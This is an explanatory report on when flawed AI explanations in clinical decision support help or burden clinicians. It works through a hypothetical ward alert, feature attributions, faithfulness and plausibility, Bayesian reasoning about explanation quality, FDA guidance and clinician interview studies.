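# When imperfect AI explanations help clinicians, and when they become a burden

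## What explanations in clinical decision support are, and how they can be wrong

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to flag patients whose condition may be worsening, to mark suspicious regions on X-rays and to suggest diagnoses. Older systems applied rules that a doctor could check by hand. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives its own formula from the records of thousands of past patients. The formula is usually too large for anyone to read, so developers often add an explanation. An explanation is whatever the system shows as the reason for its output, such as a list of factors or a paragraph of text. The field that builds these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

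A clinical decision support system computes its explanations as well as its predictions, and an explanation can be incomplete or wrong even when the prediction is right. A flawed explanation may still help, depending on what is wrong with it and what the clinician already knows.

Mrs Dunmore, 74, is on a surgical ward three days after a bowel operation. She has chronic lung disease and has used two litres of oxygen a minute at home for years. She has had the same on the ward, but the hospital record has no field for home oxygen, and the nurses only began charting the flow this evening. At two in the morning, an alert shows a 32% risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. It lists three factors: respiratory rate 26, new oxygen requirement, and heart rate 108.

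The 32% is the prediction. Taken literally, it means that of 100 patients with readings like Mrs Dunmore's, about 32 will die or need intensive care in the next day. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used a real model that predicts the same outcome. The ward's screen shows an alert whenever the risk passes 20%. Most alerts at the 32% level are false alarms, however good the model is. From the number alone, a doctor learns that something may be wrong with Mrs Dunmore. With the three factors, the doctor also knows to start by checking her lungs.

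### The forms an explanation takes

The list on the alert is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input moved the prediction. Most such methods compare the patient with a reference, here the average patient on the ward, whose predicted risk is 5%. They divide the difference between the two predicted risks among the inputs. The contributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model, x is her readings and x′ is the reference. Here, that total is 27 percentage points.

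| Input | Mrs Dunmore's value | Contribution (points) | Shown on the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ward patient | | 5 | |
| Respiratory rate | 26 a minute | +11 | yes |
| Oxygen flow | 2 litres, charted as up from 0 | +9 | yes |
| Lactate test ordered | 01:10 | +5 | no |
| Heart rate | 108 a minute | +4 | yes |
| Age | 74 | +1 | no |
| Blood pressure | normal | −3 | no |
| Predicted risk | | 32 | |

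A common way to calculate the contributions is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. We can illustrate it with just breathing and oxygen if we assume that the other inputs add their points independently. With both at the ward average, the model gives 5%. Her respiratory rate alone raises this to 9%, her oxygen flow alone to 7%, and the two together to 25%. So breathing adds 4 points if it enters the calculation first and 18 if it enters second. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 11. Oxygen adds 2 points if it enters first and 16 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 9.

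Some studies report contributions in percentage points, and others in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In *Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, on suspected kidney stones, the contributions add up to the difference between a patient's predicted probability and the population mean. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* uses log-odds, so a contribution of +0.5 raises a 5% risk to 8% and a 32% risk to 44%. A reader who takes log-odds for percentage points will misjudge how much each contribution changes the risk.

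For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the regions that most affected the prediction. If software reads Mrs Dunmore's chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, the map might highlight the base of her right lung. It doesn't show what the software detected there, because the same highlight would fit pneumonia, fluid or a partly collapsed lung.

A system can also show similar past cases, such as five earlier patients with readings close to hers, four of whom went to intensive care. The value of this comparison depends on how the software decides which patients are similar. If it compares only charted values, it may choose five patients who never used oxygen at home.

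A counterfactual is a changed version of the patient for whom the prediction would be different. Had Mrs Dunmore's respiratory rate been at the ward average, the model would have predicted a 14% risk, and no alert would have appeared. Brown and colleagues used a method that searches for the fewest inputs that must be replaced with other patients' values to bring the risk below a cutoff. They also tested rules, which list conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same for almost any values of the other inputs. Reading a counterfactual as treatment advice is dangerous. An opioid would slow Mrs Dunmore's breathing and lower her predicted risk while making her worse. Attributions carry the same danger because a contribution to a prediction is not a causal effect in the world, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

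Written rationales are explanations in prose. A language model may write its reasoning before its answer (chain-of-thought), or a separate component may put an existing prediction into words. Suppose the hospital adds such a component, and the alert now reads, "Three days after bowel surgery, the patient is breathing fast with a raised heart rate, which suggests a postoperative infection." *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes an X-ray system that first predicts a finding and then generates text conditioned on it. Because the system's training text came from radiologists' reports, it can describe a wrong finding in prose that reads like a competent radiologist's.

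Displayed uncertainty is a borderline kind of explanation. A range such as "18% to 49%" around an estimate of 32% shows how uncertain the estimate is, but not why it is 32%. Explanations are also uncertain, and *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring that uncertainty, for instance by recomputing the factors on resampled data and checking how much their ranking changes.

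### Correct, faithful, plausible, complete

Explanation correctness is the extent to which an explanation's clinical statements are true of the patient. Mrs Dunmore's explanation is partly correct, because two of its three lines are true but "new oxygen requirement" is false. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate correctness on a seven-point scale.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. The oxygen line is faithful, because the charted increase from 0 to 2 litres did raise the risk estimate. The written rationale cites her surgery, which is unfaithful because the risk model has no input for surgery. She did have the operation, and it may even be why she is ill, but the model did not use it to compute the 32%.

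When the inputs are harder to inspect, researchers remove a cited factor and run the model again. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, illustrate this with an exam question about a newborn. The language model cited both the baby's heart defect and the mother's substance use. Deleting the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but deleting the substance use did not, so they counted the substance use as cited but unused. The test is rough because a deletion can garble the question, and because the test measures how the output responds, not what happens inside the model.

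Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the person reading it. The sentence about postoperative infection is highly plausible. A line reading "lactate test ordered at 01:10" would not be, since ordering a blood test harms nobody. Yet the order raised the prediction by 5 points, presumably because doctors tend to order lactate when a patient worries them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because its reader takes it for the model's reasoning. They add that nobody can detect the problem by reading the explanation, because human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility.

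Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when words are highlighted and would make better decisions, though neither kind of highlight reflects how the system reached its output.

An explanation is complete if it discloses all the critical causes of a conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition and treats completeness as one part of faithfulness. Completeness needs separate discussion here because a short list can be accurate in every line and still leave out something important. Mrs Dunmore's alert omits the lactate order, which counted for more than her heart rate. A doctor who sees only the three lines cannot know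 that part of the risk score reflects a colleague's worry from an hour before. The omission may well be deliberate. Brankovic and colleagues advise developers to put only highly relevant, actionable variables on a clinician's dashboard, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) likewise treats completeness as something to balance against compactness.

Papers use different terms for these properties. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* uses "correctness" for what this report calls faithfulness, and Sarpong and Commey use "completeness" to mean that contributions add up. The table of Mrs Dunmore's contributions has that property, but the three-line alert made from it is still incomplete. No single measure can replace the others. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's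 stated reasoning can be accurate and leave nothing out, yet still not be what produced the answer.

### When prediction and explanation come apart

Suppose that Mrs Dunmore has early pneumonia and goes to intensive care the next afternoon. The alert was right, even though its second line was false. It was right partly by luck, because if the model had treated her oxygen flow as nothing unusual, it would have given 16%, below the threshold, and no alert would have appeared.

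Suppose instead that the X-ray software labels the film "pneumonia" when the patient actually has a partly collapsed lung, which is common after abdominal surgery. The text beside the label describes a hazy area at the base of the right lung, which a radiologist would confirm. The description is correct even though the prediction is wrong.

Kayser and colleagues name four combinations of prediction and explanation. A correct prediction is "convincing" with a good explanation and "confusing" with a poor one. An incorrect prediction is "misleading" with a good explanation and "revealing" with a poor one, since the poor explanation may expose the error. The scheme concerns only correctness, so an explanation in any of the four groups may be faithful or unfaithful.

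### Why two methods list different factors for one prediction

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that practitioners consider two explanations to disagree when they differ on which factors matter most, the order of those factors, or whether a factor raises or lowers the prediction. This can happen even when both explanations are calculated correctly for the same model and the same patient.

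Two explanation methods can disagree because they compare the patient with different references. Mrs Dunmore's heart rate adds 4 points when the reference is the average ward patient. If it was 107 yesterday, it adds almost nothing when the reference is her own readings from that day. When a screen does not state its reference, the reader has to guess which comparison it shows.

Another is how the method treats an "absent" input. A computer cannot simply leave out the respiratory rate, so each method has to replace it with something. The choice matters most when inputs rise and fall together. For example, a simpler model might use only oxygen flow and give Mrs Dunmore a risk of 25%, against an average of 5%, on a ward where fast breathing and high oxygen flow always occur together. One version of the Shapley value substitutes other patients' respiratory rates. This never changes the risk,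 so oxygen flow gets all 20 points. A second version uses the expected risk given the known inputs. Her oxygen flow can be inferred from her respiratory rate, so whichever input is added first gets 20 points and the other gets none. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 10. The second version therefore lists respiratory rate as a leading factor, while the first leaves it out.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they cite a mathematical result that no method can have every property one would reasonably want. When two methods give different lists, there is therefore often no single right one. Some disagreement does come from a fault, such as too few random samples in the calculation, and Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explain the same output against the same reference before interpreting a mismatch. Other disagreement hardly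 matters at the bedside. Brankovic and colleagues note that respiratory rate and oxygen flow can both point to the same trouble with breathing.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) built interview scenarios from a real deterioration model. For one patient, two explanation methods each listed three factors behind a correct prediction. The top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. The researchers asked intensive-care clinicians what they thought of the difference.

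### Reliance, trust and what the clinician already knows

Reliance is how a clinician acts on advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a doctor starts antibiotics because the software has called a collapsed lung pneumonia. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the nurse knows that the explanation "new oxygen requirement" is false and dismisses the alert, although Mrs Dunmore is getting worse. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. When the predicted risk is 32%, only the outcome shows whether the advice was correct, so a decision that was sensible when made can later look like an error.

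Trust is the attitude behind the behaviour. Trust calibration means matching that attitude to the system's reliability, or what Rahman and colleagues call its "real-world performance", both overall and in each case. A doctor who expects about a third of these alerts to come true is well calibrated overall. But if she gives every alert a one-third chance, including one that rests on a charting gap, she is not calibrated to the case. An explanation might help her judge individual alerts if it shows which ones have weak grounds.

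Whether a clinician can tell that an explanation is wrong depends on two kinds of knowledge that are easy to confuse. Domain expertise is knowledge of the kind of task, such as reading chest X-rays or recognising sepsis. Patient familiarity is knowledge of the individual patient. The doctor on call tonight has fifteen years in intensive care but has never met Mrs Dunmore. He knows what a respiratory rate of 26 can mean three days after bowel surgery, but nothing on the screen would lead him to doubt what it says about her oxygen. The nurse qualified last spring and has looked after Mrs Dunmore since the operation. She sees at once that the oxygen is not new, but may be less sure how much the breathing matters.

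## Theory: why a flawed explanation can still carry information

An explanation that contains a false statement can still inform a doctor in two ways. It can direct the doctor to true facts about the patient, whether or not those facts drove the model's prediction, and it can be evidence of whether the prediction is right. A flaw that makes the explanation useless in one of these ways may not affect the other.

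### Facts about the patient

The doctor did not know that Mrs Dunmore was breathing 26 times a minute until he read the alert. The alert's line about her oxygen is false, but that doesn't make the respiratory rate wrong. He can count her breaths again, listen to her lungs and ask the nurse how she has been.

A fact in an explanation can be useful even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. The written rationale was unfaithful when it cited her bowel operation, but a doctor who didn't know about the operation still learned something important. Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument for it afterwards, and that argument can still be sound.

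In one respect, the patient's operation is more useful to the doctor than her respiratory rate, because the 32% prediction doesn't include the operation and he can reasonably adjust for it. Her respiratory rate already accounts for 11 of those 32 percentage points. If he sees the prediction, then reads "respiratory rate 26" and raises his own estimate to 40%, he has counted her respiratory rate twice. But he can only know which facts the prediction includes if the explanation is faithful, so faithfulness still matters to a doctor who wants to combine the prediction with what he sees at the bedside.

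The nurse learns nothing from the line about respiratory rate, because she charted it herself. The false line is informative because it shows her that the model used a misleading record.

### Evidence about the prediction

Suppose a different system's alerts are right 70% of the time, and its explanations look poor to clinicians for 30% of the right alerts and 70% of the wrong ones. Over 1,000 alerts, these invented rates give the following counts.

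| | Explanation looks good | Explanation looks poor | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert is right | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Alert is wrong | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Share that are right | 84% | 50% | 70% |

A clinician who is 70% confident in an alert should lower her confidence to 50% if the explanation is poor and raise it to about 84% if the explanation looks good.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds:

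new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the alert is right, divided by how often it appears when the alert is wrong. Here the old odds are 70 to 30 and the ratio for a poor explanation is 30/70, so the new odds are even.

If explanations looked poor for 30% of the wrong alerts too, the ratio would be 1. An alert with a poor explanation would then be right 70% of the time, like any other alert, so the clinician would learn nothing about the prediction from the poor explanation.

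A flaw in an explanation is evidence only to someone who notices it. The explanation of Mrs Dunmore's risk looks good to the doctor on call but poor to the nurse. The nurse has reason to distrust the displayed risk, but not to conclude that Mrs Dunmore is well. Without the oxygen error, the model would have given 16%, which is half the displayed risk but still three times the ward average.

A clinician gains nothing by rejecting outright the alerts whose chance of being right has fallen to 50%. If she rejects all 420 alerts with poor explanations in the table, she correctly discards 210 and wrongly discards 210. Together with the 490 right alerts she accepts, that makes 700 correct decisions, the same number as if she had accepted every alert.

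She gains if she uses the explanations to decide which alerts to check more closely. The 420 alerts with poor explanations include 210 wrong ones, while 420 alerts picked at random would include about 126. Suppose that her own judgement, without the system, is right 60% of the time. If she accepts the alerts with good explanations and judges the other 420 herself, she makes 490 + 252 = 742 correct decisions, compared with 700 for the system alone and 600 for her alone. The gain of 42 over the system alone depends on her still being right 60% of the time when the explanation is poor, and those cases may be harder than average.

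### Where the clinician starts

The same evidence can change people's estimates by different amounts. Suppose both the doctor and the nurse think Mrs Dunmore has a chest infection, and the explanation draws their attention to findings that double the odds of heart failure. The doctor had put heart failure at 30%, so his odds go from 30:70 to 60:70, or about 46%. The nurse, who has watched Mrs Dunmore for three days, had put it at 5%, so her odds go from 5:95 to 10:95, or about 9.5%.

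Neither shift matters to Mrs Dunmore unless it changes what someone does. A clinician acts when the probability of a disease passes some threshold, which depends on the benefit B of acting if the patient has the disease and the harm H of acting if she does not. The expected benefit and harm are equal at the probability t where t × B = (1 − t) × H, so the threshold is t = H/(B + H).

Suppose an ultrasound of the heart is worth ordering when the probability of heart failure is above 15%, which means that the benefit of testing a patient who has it is nearly six times the harm of testing one who doesn't. At 9.5%, the nurse would still not ask for one. Reading the explanation made her reconsider heart failure, but it did not change the patient's care.

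Now suppose the alternative diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, which can kill quickly but is treatable. Missing a clot is so much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan that the threshold might be 8%, which means the benefit of scanning a patient who has a clot is more than eleven times the harm of scanning one who doesn't. The same shift from 5% to 9.5% now crosses the threshold, so the nurse should ask for the scan.

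The doctor was already above both thresholds at 30%, so he would have ordered either test without the explanation that moved him to 46%. The explanation changes his decision only if another threshold lies between those figures, for instance if he would start treating a clot before the scan once the probability of one reached 40%. Evidence against a diagnosis might be more useful to him. An explanation that cut the odds of heart failure to two-fifths of their starting value would lower his estimate from 30% to just under 15%, and Mrs Dunmore would not need the ultrasound.

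How much a clinician gains from an explanation depends on how far her estimate lies from the point where she would act differently, so a confident clinician does not always gain less than an uncertain one. Very confident clinicians, however, are usually far from that point. If a clinician would act differently at 15%, the odds must rise about 3.4 times from an estimate of 5%, but more than 17 times from an estimate of 1%. A three-line explanation on a screen is unlikely to justify the larger change.

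### What reading an explanation costs

Reading an explanation takes time and thought, so its benefit has to be weighed against the value of what else the clinician could have done with them. Suppose a doctor gets 40 alerts in a night and spends 90 seconds on each explanation, which adds up to an hour. If the explanations change one decision, the hour was well spent if he catches a clot, but not if he merely orders a routine blood test earlier.

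He spends this time on every alert but benefits only when a decision changes. A line that repeats what the nurse knows takes her as long to read as a new one, and one that contradicts her takes longer because she has to work out whether she or the record is wrong. Learning how large these burdens are requires observing real wards.

Shorter explanations take less attention to read, but they leave more out. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a paradox in the field, because detailed explanations that reflect a model's workings can overwhelm readers, while simple ones are incomplete or misleading. The paper's argument concerns large neural networks, where the conflict is severe. Explanations of a ward risk score with a few familiar inputs can come closer to being both easy to follow and faithful to the model.

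An explanation can also mislead. In the table, 90 wrong alerts come with good explanations. Even a clinician who reasons perfectly will raise her confidence in each of them from 70% to 84%, because any imperfect clue sometimes points the wrong way. It is worse if good explanations accompany right and wrong alerts equally often and she still relies on them. Her confidence then rises to 84% when the chance that the alert is right is still 70%, and she has also spent time reading the explanation.

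The second error is easy to make because explanations can raise trust whatever their quality. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people trusted a recommendation more simply because it came with an explanation. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) think the risk is particularly great when a language model displays its "reasoning". Prose in the form "first I considered, then I concluded" resembles the way a person thinks through a problem, so readers may treat the system as able to exercise judgement. If they also believe that it knows more than they do, they may defer to it. Lack and colleagues want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not claim that such text always increases deference. But it does explain why a written rationale needs stronger evidence behind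 it than a plain list. A fluent paragraph may persuade a doctor that the checking has already been done, whereas he can check a listed item such as "Respiratory rate 26" himself.

### Can an explanation vouch for one decision?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot confirm that an individual decision is right, and recommended that hospitals rely instead on thorough testing of the model. Babic and colleagues, as reported in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, warned that a rationale attached to an opaque model after the fact gives its reader "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works.

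Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, add that explanations are sometimes wrong and that the person reading one cannot necessarily tell when. Approximate explanations also tend to be less accurate when the model is close to switching from one answer to another, which is when a clinician would most want help. They propose that experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify it. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical testing showed that it was effective.

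They are right that Mrs Dunmore's three factors do not guarantee the 32%, and a hospital that treated them as a guarantee would be making a serious mistake. But an explanation can inform a decision without guaranteeing that the prediction is right. In the table, a poor explanation lowers the chance that an alert is right from 70% to 50%, while a good one still leaves about one alert in six wrong. Doctors use many tests of about that strength.

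Doctors know how strong those tests are because someone has measured them, whereas the 30% and 70% in the table are invented. To find the real figures, a hospital would have to show explanations to its own clinicians and count how often the poor ones accompany wrong alerts. Without those figures, a doctor can't know whether a strange-looking explanation should lower his confidence by 20 points or by none. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that unstable explanations may add uncertainty to the model's own, and without measured rates that seems fair.

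Testing the model also has a limitation, because it yields only averages. A hospital may establish that alerts like this one come true 32% of the time, but that figure doesn't show that Mrs Dunmore's oxygen chart has a gap. The nurse finds the error because the system lists oxygen as a factor.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 publications on this dispute and find no consensus and no trend towards one. They record two replies to the comparison with medicines. The first is that results from drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail when it moves to another hospital in the same city. In Thailand, for example, poor lighting made many eye photographs unusable for a model that had outperformed experts in development. The second is that a doctor who prescribes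 lithium knows her reasons for prescribing it, even though nobody fully understands how the drug works, but a doctor who uses an opaque model does not know what weighed in the decision. On this view, a list of weighted factors would not be an adequate explanation, but it could be a first step towards one.

Blackman and Veerapen, however, think a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would with those in a drug trial, without an explanation of the output. This works for age or ethnicity. It would not have helped with Mrs Dunmore, even if the training data included many 74-year-old women with lung disease, because the fault was in one evening's charting.

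At the other extreme, *Explainable AI in Healthcare* calls explainability an imperative even when explanations are unstable, misleading or burdensome, provided that a clinician oversees the process. That assumes the clinician can spot the misleading ones, which the critics deny. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote offers a more useful criterion: opacity is a problem insofar as it may stop a model from working in new settings or stop clinicians from making good decisions with it. By that criterion, a hospital would judge an explanation by the decisions people make with it.

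### Must the reader be able to verify the answer?

Fok and Weld apply that kind of test and argue, pessimistically, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a program that claims a maze has a way out and draws the path. Searching for a path takes a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. A person with the drawing can accept the right answers quickly and spend her effort on the others. Without it, she must trust the program blindly or solve the maze herself.

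Fok and Weld's survey covers 29 combinations of study and task. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance. Another 21 showed no such gain, including the only clinical task, the treatment of sepsis. In the remaining three, the team outperformed both, but it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the successes came from mazes and questions with definite answers.

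Unlike a route through a maze, most clinical predictions can't be verified from an explanation. No explanation at two in the morning can prove that Mrs Dunmore will need intensive care tomorrow, because the outcome depends partly on chance and on things nobody has measured. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation may still expose a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They also accept that some studies have found a benefit when the error is this glaring, but they give two reasons why explanations seldom help in this way. The system can be wrong for a believable reason, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also be right for a wrong reason, as with Mrs Dunmore, and a clinician who spots the flaw may then reject a correct alert. Even a clinician who avoids that mistake has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation has saved her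 no time.

Partial verification can be enough, however, and Fok and Weld agree, suggesting that a drawing of 90% of the path might still make a maze easy enough to check. In terms of Bayes' rule, a complete valid path is the extreme case, because it can never appear when the maze has no way out and so proves that there is one. Counting Mrs Dunmore's breaths gives much weaker evidence, but it takes a minute and confirms or removes one of the grounds for the alert. A false oxygen line does not prove that Mrs Dunmore is stable, just as a drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out.

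The clinician with 742 correct decisions shows that a partial clue could in principle produce complementary performance. She follows the strategy Fok and Weld themselves recommend, which is to rely on whichever party is more likely to be right in each case. But the calculation assumed that her accuracy stays at 60% where the system is weak, which may not hold. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays, some with software advice and some without. Unaided, the physicians were right on 45% of the images the software had read correctly, but only 24% of those it had misread. If the images that software misreads are also harder for people, sending those images back to people gains little.

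Solomon and colleagues also tried to build an explanation that readers could use to check the AI's advice. The software displayed its diagnosis with four X-rays on which physicians had confirmed the same condition, so that the reader could compare them with the new X-ray. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 69% with these examples, 65% with a heatmap and 64% with the advice alone. The margins of error overlap so widely that the differences may be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was between 25% and 27% with either explanation or with the advice alone.

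This result gives little support to verification, but the display may not have given physicians much chance to verify the AI's advice. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that showing only the path to the recommended exit would not help, because nobody could compare it with the others, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. Showing four examples of pneumonia is like showing the path to one exit. A physician who suspects a collapsed lung would need examples of that as well.

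An explanation also has to give the clinician information that a plain confidence score doesn't, since the score takes only a second to read. If explanations look poor mainly when the confidence score is low, the clinician gains little by reading them.

### The FDA and independent review

United States law regulates clinical software partly according to whether a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision rather than replace it. Its developers must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not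 rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of these criteria. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a new version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It replaced that new version on 29 January. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes the 6 January revision as helpful clarifications that keep many existing policies.

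So that clinicians can review a recommendation independently, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA also warns against information overload and wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first. In one example, it treats a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the training data or the key variables behind a recommendation.

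No explanation can meet the criterion if the decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that a professional with a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for one kind of software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few familiar inputs. But if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is still regulated as a device. Mrs Dunmore's alert also covers the next 24 hours, so it would almost certainly be regulated as a device too, however good its explanation.

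The criterion assumes that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation will use her own judgement. Fok and Weld's survey suggests that this often fails, because people can read the grounds for an answer without being able to tell whether it is right. The criterion also assumes that the displayed variables are the ones that produced the recommendation. The FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, but does not recommend checking whether the explanation is faithful. Because the statute concerns what the software is *intended* to enable, a product could in principle qualify even if its explanation has never helped anyone catch an error.

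The advice on missing data could have helped on the ward. If the alert had shown that there were no oxygen readings before that evening, the doctor on call would have had a reason to ask the nurse about them.

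## Interviews: what clinicians say they want from explanations

Clinicians can say in interviews which facts they look for in an explanation, and why. This doesn't establish whether those facts would improve their decisions, because they are usually discussing a hypothetical case and no patient is affected. They may also misjudge what would influence them during a night shift. Only an experiment can test whether the explanation they prefer is the one that helps them most.

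### Emergency staff and intensive care staff

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked each group to imagine an alert that contradicted their own view. The intensive care clinicians were to imagine a model predicting a cardiac arrest within minutes in a patient nobody had been worried about, and the emergency clinicians a model ranking as high risk a patient who seemed generally well.

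Clinicians in both departments wanted to know which patient features had led to the prediction, so they could compare the model's reasons with their own. They also expected to use the explanation to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

All four emergency clinicians described acting on incomplete information with "a thousand things going on at once". A short list of factors would help them see what to check in a patient they may have only just met. Intensive care clinicians already know why each patient is there and did not want explanations that repeated it. Age, for example, may strongly affect the model's prediction, but displaying it is useless if staff would do the same for a patient of any age. The intensive care clinicians wanted to see the change in the patient's condition that had led to the prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that similar past cases and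 counterfactuals would only overload them when they had minutes to act.

A sample of ten people is too small to establish a difference between two specialties, and most of these ten already knew something about machine learning. The departments also differ in ways other than how well staff know their patients. But the theory would predict this contrast, because a line that repeats what the reader already knows takes time to read and cannot change a decision.

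The ten clinicians would accept a model that was sometimes inaccurate as long as they understood why, for instance that it had no access to part of a patient's history. On Mrs Dunmore's ward, there might be a note under every alert that the model has no information about oxygen used at home. But the clinicians were talking about models with known limits, and neither imaginary alert came with a false explanation. They may not accept a screen that presents "new oxygen requirement" as a fact.

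### What is normal for this patient

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) reports on three focus groups with 21 nurses and doctors who look after critically ill children in Pittsburgh. The groups saw five mock-up screens for a model that predicts death in hospital, each with the predicted risk, a chart of Shapley-value contributions, and the child's measurements plotted over time.

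The participants used the chart to judge whether a prediction made clinical sense. They objected to a high predicted risk that rested on a low Glasgow Coma Scale score in a child who was sedated and paralysed. The scale grades consciousness by how a patient opens the eyes, speaks and moves, so a child on those drugs will score low whatever the state of the brain. The explanation could be correct and faithful, because the score was low and did raise the prediction, but it would still mislead anyone who did not know about the drugs. The nurse who gave the sedative would dismiss the explanation at once, while a doctor arriving from another ward would need to see the child's treatments on the screen, as the participants requested.

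They also wanted to know what was normal for the patient. They used the plots to find each child's usual values and to look for possible errors in the readings. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) found that nurses and doctors in Brisbane also needed to know a patient's usual values. The 15 people they interviewed worked with a simple deterioration score that did not account for these values, such as an oxygen saturation that is always low because of chronic lung disease. One doctor thought the trend was the most important part of the data, because some patients' heart rates are always high.

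A trend can show a doctor who has never met the patient what is normal for her, and show a nurse who already knows this that something has changed. Participants in Pittsburgh thought that a child whose predicted risk had been high for days might worry them less than one whose risk was lower but had just gone up. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 15 German clinicians about a model for heart failure. One of them, a cardiologist, made a similar point, saying that a risk of 83% meant little but that learning it had risen tenfold would prompt an immediate call to the patient.

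But a trend can mislead if the record is incomplete. If the software fills the gap in Mrs Dunmore's oxygen chart with zeros, the plot will show a sudden jump to two litres, repeating the original error in a more convincing form. Leaving the gap blank would avoid this.

Barda and colleagues also found differences between professions. Nurses wanted to know about important changes and to have information that would help them intervene or justify calling a doctor. Physicians wanted help deciding which patients to see first. They liked displays they could explore, whereas nurses tended to prefer simple, fixed ones. All the nurses attended the same session, so some of these differences may reflect how that one conversation went.

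### First visits and returning patients

*Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) describes how a clinician's needs change between a first visit and a later one. The paper's model predicts whether a patient with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. At a first visit, the clinician is still getting to know the case and wants to understand what is causing the risk. At a later visit, she already knows the patient and is more interested in whether the risk has changed since the last visit and whether the treatment is working.

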